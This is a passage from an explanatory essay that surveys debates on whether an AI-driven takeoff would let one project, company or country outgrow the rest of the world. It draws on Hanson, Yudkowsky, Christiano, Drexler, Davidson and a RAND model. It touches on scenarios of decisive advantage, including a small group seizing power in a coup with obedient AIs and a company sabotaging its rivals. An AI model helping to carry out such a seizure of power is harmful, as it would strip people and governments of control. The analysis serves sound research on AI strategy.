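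They have also moved their forecasts both later and earlier. The scenario used 2027 because it was the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

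The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that by mid-2026 events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its correction to the earlier model matters more for how far ahead one company could get. That model hadn't counted the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better algorithm. Including this time makes very fast takeoffs less likely, and a slower takeoff gives competitors more time to respond. On one combined measure of capability, the best Chinese models were about four months behind, although the update says the true gap was probably larger.

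### Would small differences grow?

Some people expect one project to pull ahead even if several start close together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that even a small lead in automated AI research becomes insurmountable. Once AI does the research, the project with the best AI progresses fastest, which gives it an even better AI. On this view, a world with several equal competitors is unstable because small differences in research ability compound.

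Whether they do depends on the returns to research. Suppose two projects share nothing and one starts 10% ahead in capability. As with two economies, that percentage lead grows by itself only if the exponent in Ord's equation is above 1. With an exponent of 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 1% by the time the follower is 100 times as capable as it was at the start.

A lasting difference in speed matters more than a head start. If one project always grows 10% faster than the other, it doubles eleven times while the other doubles ten times. By the time the slower one has improved about a thousandfold, the faster one is twice as capable, which is hardly an insurmountable lead. With strongly hyperbolic growth, the gap would be far larger. So the instability argument doesn't depend on a discontinuity, but it does depend on strongly increasing returns, little sharing, and the follower having no offsetting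 advantage, such as more chips.

### What the leader needs from everyone else

A project can make software progress without much help, at least for a while. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that developers can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion, one company could complete it with the chips it already has.

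The leading project would still have to get its chips from somewhere. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 and earns $35 billion, so it relies on investors as well as chip makers and power companies. A company like this can hide its newest model, but if it keeps too many products off the market, it loses the income that funds its research.

The project would need even more from outside to turn superior software into economic or military dominance. When Grace's reading group discussed a project with a billion-dollar budget, one participant argued that the project wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could gain control of the armed forces. Christiano replied that the project would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have only a modest share of world output at 10,000 times. He thought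 governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets than the company was to seize everyone else's.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection. If military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, better AI gives a decisive advantage only when the lead is big enough to produce something like a way around nuclear deterrence.

Christiano did see one way for a small project to pull ahead of everyone. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely because almost everyone would have to be surprised. Investors and governments who saw it coming would bid up the price of chips and researchers beforehand, and other companies would start their own projects.

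Lifland suggested that one company could become dominant without a surprise or a large technical lead. Even if several companies have nearly equal AI, the government might favour one of them and use its systems for everything. That company could then probably crush its competitors.

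## The case that growth would spread across many projects

Hanson has argued since 2008 that no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

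He still thinks AI could make the world economy double every few months instead of about every fifteen years. But in *AI Risk Again* (2023), he doubts that one venture could account for most of this growth, because ventures and innovations have always been small compared to the world economy.

### Lumpy and smooth innovation

Hanson's argument depends on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of the total progress comes from a few big advances. Suppose ten projects keep their discoveries secret, and each discovery is equally likely to go to any of them. If progress consists of 1,000 equally useful discoveries, the average project makes 100 and the luckiest makes about 115. If the same progress consists of only ten discoveries, the luckiest project typically makes about three, and three or four projects make none.

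Hanson thinks innovation is mostly smooth. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points to citations of academic papers, which aren't lumpy in any field, but citations are only a rough guide to how much a paper improved anything. In *AI Risk Again*, he points out that the world economy's doubling time has been fairly steady, which fits a world where most innovations are tiny compared to the total. Steady growth is better evidence about innovation in general than about AI. AI research could have been very lumpy without affecting world growth, because it was such a small part of the economy.

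He also expects AI progress in particular to be smooth because he sees intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks. In a 2010 post, he imagined geniuses who discover a deep theory of cities, design a city so good that everyone pays to move there, and use the profits to conquer the world. The land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, but nobody worries about such a takeover, because cities work well by getting many details right.

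When the two debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. If so, one change to the design could improve performance on nearly every task. As evidence, he noted that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Hanson answered that this correlation could have other causes, such as brain chemistry that affects all tasks, so clever people may not have a better design.

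Hanson also expected discoveries to leak. He argued that if a project has thirty insights that others lack, the others probably have thirty that it lacks, and both sets are constantly spreading. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secrets by spending a bit more money. When Hanson asked why firms don't do that, Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency does so successfully.

They then discussed the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that a company whose brain emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. Brain emulations are computer simulations of particular human brains. Hanson thought that even being twice as good at one thing is rarely a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded that this was true in practice, citing a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

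Yudkowsky had earlier argued that the effect of sharing discoveries depends on how smooth progress is. If progress is smooth enough, nobody dominates even if everyone hoards their discoveries. If it is steeper, one participant's gains compound and they pull ahead when everyone hoards, but not when everyone trades. If there are cliffs, a single discovery can let someone take over despite earlier sharing. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs. Hanson agreed that this was possible but wanted a much better argument that AI was so unlike every earlier technology.

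### What an isolated project gives up

Suppose the ten projects make 100 discoveries each, and nine of them trade with one another. Each of the nine can use 900 discoveries, while the tenth has only its own 100. Kokotajlo's hoarding project avoids this problem because it can use whatever others publish. It would have 1,000 discoveries while each of the others had 900, an advantage of 11%. But firms often sell their innovations instead of publishing them, and a project that hides its best work has less to trade for them.

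In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he returned to in the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that futurists habitually underestimate how much people depend on one another. They imagine self-sufficient space colonies, or machines that can make anything without outside suppliers. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and Hanson expected the trading groups to stay far ahead.

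To grow larger than the rest of the world, a project would also have to stop everyone else from using its key innovation throughout that growth. It would have to coordinate its own enormous operations too, which Hanson regards as difficult for any organisation.

In a more recent debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Hanson said that growth has usually depended more on spreading innovations than on inventing them, so it is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole for long. Shapira replied that an idea could get from one part of a giant AI to another in under a millisecond.

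This is a good reply if the AI already does as much thinking as an entire industry, because it would then have the benefits of a large community without the delays. But a rival's AI would have the same advantage internally, and neither project could use that advantage to obtain chips or discoveries that only outsiders have. Shapira's point is therefore a reason to expect faster growth, but it favours one project only if that project has far more AI labour than the others.

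### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI progress would likely be gradual, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are trying, someone will therefore build the worse version first. For example, AI that can raise the world's output by 50% in a year should come before AI that can double it.

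By the time a company builds the more powerful system, its competitors and the world's governments will already be using AI that is almost as good. The system will give the company an advantage over them, but a much smaller one than it would today.

The argument assumes that a system almost as good as another is almost as useful, which isn't always true. Hanson himself makes an exception for brain emulation, because an emulation that almost works is not worth much. If one group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already cheap, its emulations could work for far less than human wages, and the group could become enormously rich.

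Language models are less like this, because people pay for them even though they make mistakes. There might still be thresholds later. An AI that does 99% of a job and leaves 1% to a person can make that person at most 100 times as productive, and this limit disappears when the AI can do the last 1%. The first project to automate that last 1% would have a real advantage, though perhaps only until its rivals closed the same small gap.

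Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also concedes that a major nation could pull away from the rest of the world even if a company could not. Hanson's point about isolation helps explain the difference. A country with a quarter of the world's output has many of its suppliers at home, so it loses much less by cutting itself off than a company would.

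### Many services, many tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report, the engineer Eric Drexler describes what a distributed takeoff might look like. He proposes that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a fairly narrow task, such as translating, suggesting designs, testing systems, or monitoring them after release. Different firms could supply these services.

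Hanson discusses Drexler's proposal in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Drexler separates the service of doing a task from the service of learning how to do it. For example, developers use other AI services to design, train and test a translation system's replacement, instead of having the system redesign itself. The reviewer Peter McCluskey described this as taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement. AI would still speed up the development of better AI, but the speed-up would happen across an industry instead of within a single system. Drexler expects superintelligent services to exist by the time anyone can easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, so there would be little reason to want one.

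Critics doubted that the services would stay separate. The AI researcher Rohin Shah noted that in deep learning, training one system to do a whole task tends to work better than assembling a system from parts. He thought services would probably come first, but a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer. If people have to divide the work into narrow tasks and check each one, the cure might arrive hours or months later than if a single agent did all the work.

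Hanson replied that economists know a lot about when firms make things themselves rather than buy them. A firm tends to make something itself when making it requires close coordination with the firm's main decisions or when it is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow into the few giant monopolies that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce.

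The philosopher Magnus Vinding draws a broader distinction between two meanings of intelligence, an individual's cognitive ability and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes clever people, but also rockets, mines, factories and a great deal of inherited knowledge.

Machines that surpass people could make growth explode if individual ability is by far the main limit on growth. Vinding finds it more plausible that ability is one limit among many, so that progress depends on improving a whole set of tools together and no single tool can improve far faster than the others. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, while tools and culture have changed enormously. Losing all combustion engines in 1950 would have stopped economic growth until people had rebuilt them.

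He also points out that computers have become superhuman at more and more tasks while world economic growth has slowed, from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence. Population growth slowed over the same period, so economic growth might have fallen even if human minds were the main limit. The engine example has a similar problem, because something can be essential without being what holds growth back.

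Vinding expects growth to continue roughly on its existing path, while Hanson and Drexler both think AI could make it explosively fast. All three expect the gains to come from many systems and industries.

### The value of ordinary work

Another argument for a distributed takeoff is based on how people would use AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* in 2025, responding to AI company leaders who expect AI to transform the economy mainly through research and development (R&D).

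Erdil and Barnett estimate that R&D accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year over that period. About half of that came from workers having more machines, buildings and other capital. Another 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity, the part that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Official estimates attribute 0.2 points of this to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 to public R&D. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

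They then compared R&D with labour in general. In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, an elasticity of about 0.6. They think the elasticity for R&D is about a fifth of that. Doubling all labour would therefore raise output by about 52%, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be only about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%.

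The 20% figure probably understates the importance of R&D, because new technology also leads firms to buy more capital. In the standard Solow-Swan model, capital per worker stops growing if technology does. If capital's elasticity is 0.4, counting the investment that R&D eventually causes raises R&D's contribution from 0.4 to about 0.67 percentage points a year. That is 35% of the growth in output per hour, still well under half.

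Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can take over research. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only 6 require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those 6. The others involve work like preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies. An AI that could do all of these tasks could also do a large share of other people's jobs.

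They therefore expect the takeoff to be "diffuse and salient". Automation would spread through most of the economy, and people would notice it because it would displace many workers before growth became explosive. A single laboratory would be unlikely to transform the world while everyone else carried on as before.

Critics have replied that AI research may be unusually easy to automate. It involves much less physical work than medicine, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. Researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require a human to do AI research.

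They also replied that the uses of AI that add most to GDP may not be the ones that add most to power. A government that used AI to improve chips, weapons and cyberattacks might gain a larger advantage over its rivals than one that automated its shops and offices, even if its economy grew less.

This second reply matters for the question of who pulls ahead. Erdil and Barnett make a good case that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. But a company might use its best systems for AI research, even when other uses would be more valuable to the world, because it thinks the resulting lead will be worth more than the revenue it gives up. Whether this would work depends partly on how soon research runs into bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

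### Few, large and general systems

Some of the assumptions behind the distributed view look less plausible now than they once did. In 2008, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that someone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought more highly of Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Companies now train large language models on huge amounts of text, and one model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. So far this looks more like Shah's prediction than Drexler's collection of narrow services.

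Hanson was right, though, when he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows. Language models do this by learning from human writing. In 2011, he also said that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. A competitor can buy the same hardware and train on much of the same text, so neither has to remain one project's advantage.

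A very general system could also be the product of many small innovations. Drexler's argument requires the tasks to stay separate, while Hanson's only requires that no single discovery puts one developer far ahead. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a 2022 passage that describes machine learning systems as gradually improving and relatively close to each other in ability. If several companies have similar general systems, Hanson can be right about how AI's gains spread across projects even if he is wrong about how AI works.

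The greater difficulty for Hanson's argument is the cost of these systems. In 2008, he listed differences in resources among the factors that make competitors' results more unequal. He also noted that the best competitor tends to be further ahead of the second best when there are fewer competitors. Both factors are more likely to matter with large general models, because few companies can pay to train them.

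Selling the models may concentrate the market further. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra find fierce competition among model developers, but also large economies of scale and scope. Training a $10 billion model costs $1,000 per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $10 per customer for one with a billion. A company can also use one model for many products. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip towards a few firms, and that with more powerful AI this could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

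*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, disputes the view of some prominent legal scholars and economists that AI may be a market that naturally ends up with one supplier. Even a market with only four or five suppliers would be very different from a local takeoff, as long as none could shut out the others.

But competition between projects doesn't ensure that nations or people share the growth evenly. When suppliers compete, prices fall and more of the gains go to their customers. The customers who gain most may be those who already have the factories, electricity and money to use cheap AI, and they could be mostly in a few countries. Hanson expects humans to prosper in an AI economy largely because they would own its ventures. Someone who owned no part of them would receive none of their profits, however many ventures there were.

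## The case that one country could outgrow the rest

Many companies can share in the growth from AI while one country ends up with nearly all of it. Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought describes how this could happen without any project suddenly gaining a large lead. In his scenario, AI makes growth accelerate for years, and a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output ends with over 99%. Davidson presents this as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world this way, but only with a large effort to stop others from copying its technology.

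### Why the larger economy might gain share

Today a country that builds twice as many factories has the same number of workers to staff them, so the extra factories add little. If AI could do all cognitive and physical work, this limit would disappear.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, the economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. This is mainly because it could reinvest far more than today's economy, in which people consume about four fifths of what they produce and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would also be cheap relative to the work they do. A $30,000 robot working around the clock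 would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

Yearly doubling is very fast, but it is still exponential, so it gives the larger economy no advantage. Let $K$ be an economy's stock of machines, including robots, and $q$ the amount of new machinery that each unit of the stock builds in a year. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = qK$$

Growth is exponential if $q$ is fixed, and superexponential if $q$ rises as the economy gets bigger, for example because more AI researchers and more manufacturing experience lead to better robots. If $q$ doubled every time $K$ quadrupled, an economy four times as large as its rival would double in half the time. Davidson's argument therefore depends both on machines building more machines and on a larger economy improving them faster.

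Growth wouldn't have to reach extreme speeds for this to matter. In one of Davidson's examples, the leader starts with 50% more output than the follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both economies follow the same accelerating path, 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years, the leader ends up seven doublings ahead. It then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

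### Trade and the need for a majority

If every country were self-contained, the largest would outgrow the rest. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, and trading partners grow together like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the other countries would form a bloc with 75% of world output, which under the hyperbolic equation would start out growing three times as fast. The United States would also struggle to bargain for a larger share, because without a deal it would grow alone and its share of world output would fall towards 0%.

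Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. With that share, it could do so even if it refused to trade, so it could also insist on trade terms that kept it ahead.

This threshold assumes that the other countries stay united. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to maintain than a trade bloc, because research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. If the other countries failed to cooperate, the leader might not need a majority.

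Davidson's precedent for one country outgrowing the rest is Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. He applies the same eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give 200%. The ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation takes China from about 20% to two thirds.

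This is a weak precedent because well over half of those 400 years came before the Industrial Revolution and Britain never came close to a majority.

A head start in automation is a more direct way to reach a majority. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, starting two years earlier means four times the production. If the United States kept a two-year lead, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 4:3, giving it 57% of the total. But Binder expects growth to be slow in the first years, because robots and the machine tools needed to build more of them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A two-year lead would therefore raise the U.S. share much less at first, and would have its full effect only if it lasted until growth had sped up.

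The country with the best AI might not be the one that grows fastest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might reinvest more of their output or care less about environmental rules. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether such a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. Binder's estimates suggest it could. An economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, compared with about 12 months at the maximum rate. Over five years, the slower economy would grow 8-fold and the faster one 32-fold, enough for the faster one to catch up with a rival that started four times its size.

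A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the European Union produces about 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together with the United States, they produce just over half, but they would lose that majority without Britain.

### No country makes everything

Davidson's equation treats output as a single quantity, but growth requires many products, and no country makes all of them. For example, advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more chips.

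Davidson agrees that a sudden break in trade would greatly reduce output, but he is not convinced by this objection. In his example, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, so the United States keeps the same majority as before. If output was doubling every week, the loss would last only a few weeks. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that kept it ahead.

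But his example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If a United States with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while other countries lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50%. Other countries might instead lose a larger share than the United States, since they would no longer have access to the best AI. Recovery could also be slower than Davidson suggests. If output doubled once a year, making up a threefold loss would take 19 months, and rivals could use that time to improve their own AI.

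### Copying and foreign factories

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by adopting technologies that already existed. If followers get every improvement as soon as the leader makes it, $q$ in the equation for machine growth is the same everywhere, and the larger economy no longer grows faster.

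Preventing this would be hard. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to study it.

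Companies in the leading country would want to make these sales because both buyer and seller gain, but the buyer's country would also learn something about the technology. To stop other countries from learning for free, the American government would have to block the sales or charge foreigners for what they learned. Blocking the sales would make the United States poorer in the short run and exclude other democracies, which Davidson thinks many Americans would oppose. A small group that had seized power in a coup might block the sales anyway, using obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. Davidson thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend existing export controls on AI chips until authoritarian countries fall behind.

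He also expects much of the new manufacturing to happen outside the leading country. AI supplies cognitive labour, which is most valuable when combined with human workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. American AI companies would compete to work with foreign manufacturers, as in the German example from Forethought. If the US government banned such deals, the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Most of the first advanced robots would therefore come from factories outside the United States. Those robots would build the next generation in the same places, so most of the growth in physical production could stay abroad.

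Kokotajlo replied that the location of the factories might not matter much. European colonisers built factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India, often through trade, and still came to dominate those places. Davidson called the analogy "chilling" but pointed out that the German government could tax production on German soil. Colonised peoples usually had no such power, so the analogy depends on assuming that host countries would lose control of their own laws.

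Kokotajlo also argued that leaks would become much rarer once AIs replaced the people who hold the secrets, because nobody could plant a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre and better AI would make the leader's computers harder to hack. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of technological diffusion, and that selling products and publishing results mattered more. Kokotajlo's argument is strong for secrets inside an AI company, if the company can keep its AIs from leaking them, but the changes he describes would do much less to stop a customer from studying a product.

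### Later splits

Davidson's last objection is that a bloc would set a dangerous precedent for its own members by outgrowing the rest of the world. He imagines 100 people who each control 1% of world output. A group of 51 could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 members of the group could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first group.

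Countries might form a bloc to outgrow the rest even if some members could later turn on others, just as coup plotters act despite the risk of being overthrown in turn. They might also use AI to make binding promises never to split. Davidson puts more weight on shared ideology, since a bloc of democracies formed to outgrow authoritarian countries might have no comparable reason to turn on some of its own members. A single country also has a government that can stop half of its economy from leaving.

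One commenter doubted that a government would keep this power. If a few people owned the AI and most citizens were poor, it would be unclear how the government could force the owners to stay.

### Resources in space

A country could also gain by seizing resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other possibilities, such as building solar farms on the high seas or filing patents on an unprecedented scale.

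Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, since other countries might notice and claim their own share. But even dividing the resources in proportion to output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries would normally catch up once its growth slowed. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system, they would have only a ninth of its resources even after matching its technology.

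*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first country to start building a Dyson swarm, a huge collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun, would have a large advantage. The panels would power the mining of asteroids to make more panels. In an earlier plan for a 31-year project of this kind, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years. The essay calculates that a rival who started four years late might need to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion instead of $500 million. Each side could also put panels closer to the Sun to shade the other's.

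One reader objected that anyone who could build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that rivals would already be racing to do so rather than waiting a year to start.

In a comment on the same essay, Davidson guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could gain a decisive advantage without going to space. The hyperbolic equation supports this. Under it, a country that starts with 60% of world output and shares no technology passes 99% once its output has grown about 200-fold and world output about 120-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that capturing the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would increase the world's energy supply 100-fold. If Earth has that much room for growth, space would matter mostly for keeping a lead.

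### Economic size and nuclear weapons

Davidson's essay left military action aside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that a huge economy doesn't let a country dominate nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't control either country, because both could threaten nuclear retaliation. Davidson agreed that leaving this out was an oversight.

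A country with nearly all of the world's output might have technology so much better than its rivals' that it could disable their nuclear weapons. That is plausible after a long period of explosive growth, but output alone doesn't guarantee it. Until it could disable those weapons, a country could produce 99% of the world's goods and still be unable to control the other countries.

### Could one company do it?

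Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it could gain by automating AI research before anyone else and then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. But it would still need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and Davidson estimates the world's stock of physical capital at $400 trillion, four times annual world GDP.

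No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. In Davidson's calculation, $1 trillion of capital doubles every month for nine months and reaches $512 trillion just before a competitor catches up in AI. But Davidson expected physical capital to double only about once a year immediately after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

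A commenter pointed out that the company could still complete nine doublings in about nine months if the doubling time started at 2.4 months and then fell steadily, halving with every three doublings.

Davidson later decided that he had also judged the company's chances at the wrong moment. The company needs to get ahead before the rest of the world has equally good AI. After that, if the rest of the world had more factories, it would gain more experience and improve its technology faster. But the rest of the world might not catch up in AI until after a software intelligence explosion had ended. By then the company would have had much more powerful AI than existed at the start, and more time to experiment with robots. Davidson concluded that a company was more likely to succeed than he had thought, but he would still bet against it.

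He suggested that the most plausible case might involve a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and then shortens. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months. To reach $400 trillion, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average. This is more than 20 times as fast as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, although Binder assumes no new technology. Some living things copy themselves within days, so such speeds are physically possible, but nobody knows how long it would take to design industrial machines that could do the same.

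Suppliers could also slow the leading company down or take much of its profit. ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leading company could buy ASML or pay ASML's suppliers to help it build its own machines. Davidson replied that even this would take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of its suppliers' output. Governments would have strong security reasons to intervene in the meantime.

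A company can refuse sales that would help its rivals more easily than a country can. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson asked why Israel as a whole would pull ahead, when an Israeli AI company would probably do most of its business with foreign firms. Unless the government took control of that trade, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company could do so by itself. The same is true of the United States. If American AI companies can trade freely, ASML and other foreign firms with something to offer are as well placed to share in the growth as American firms are.

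## A model in which early leads either fade or compound

A leader stays ahead if its advantages build on one another faster than rivals can catch up. Sytsma (2026) models both processes in one set of equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND. The model has two economies, or "blocs", a leader and a follower. An early lead either fades or keeps growing, depending on the coefficients.

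Sytsma calls the second case a decisive economic advantage. In this regime, economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The name echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but a decisive economic advantage concerns income, and a country could have one without being able to coerce anybody. It also depends on whether the gap is widening, not on its present size, so a leader only 5% richer than its rival might have one, while a leader five times as rich doesn't if the gap is closing.

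### The gaps and what changes them

The model has four gaps, each the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

The technology gap, $\Delta x$, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI supplies it. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses alongside its people. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI, and the capital gap, $\Delta\kappa$, covers other machines and buildings per person.

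A country can have good AI and make little use of it, so technology and deployment are separate. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that technology can spread widely without productivity converging. A summary of the RAND work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, applies the distinction to DeepSeek-R1, which narrowed the technology gap with American companies but did not close the gaps in deployment or hardware.

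The first three gaps change as follows, where a dot means the rate of change per year:

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ represent the leader's head start. They last between three months and two years and then fade, after which the outcome depends on the other coefficients. The table gives the ranges from which Sytsma draws those coefficients, along with their values in three of the report's illustrative cases.

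| Coefficient | What it does | Range | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_x$ | Shrinks the technology gap if negative, widens it if positive | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| $\lambda_z$ | Shrinks the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| $\lambda_h$ | Shrinks the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
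| $\beta$ | Turns experience from deployment into better technology | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| $\rho$ | Turns better technology into wider deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| $\tau$ | Holds back deployment when hardware is short | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The remaining symbol, $\Delta y$, is the gap in income per person:

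$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's technology and its deployment doubles its effective labour relative to the follower's. If both have the same capital per person, the leader's income is about 2.6 times the follower's. But higher productivity attracts investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, the leader's income is four times the follower's.

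Sytsma considers two speeds for this adjustment. It is immediate with fast capital, while with slow capital the capital gap moves 7–12% of the remaining distance toward the income gap each year. Slow capital delays the widening of the income gap but does little to prevent it.

### When hardware is plentiful

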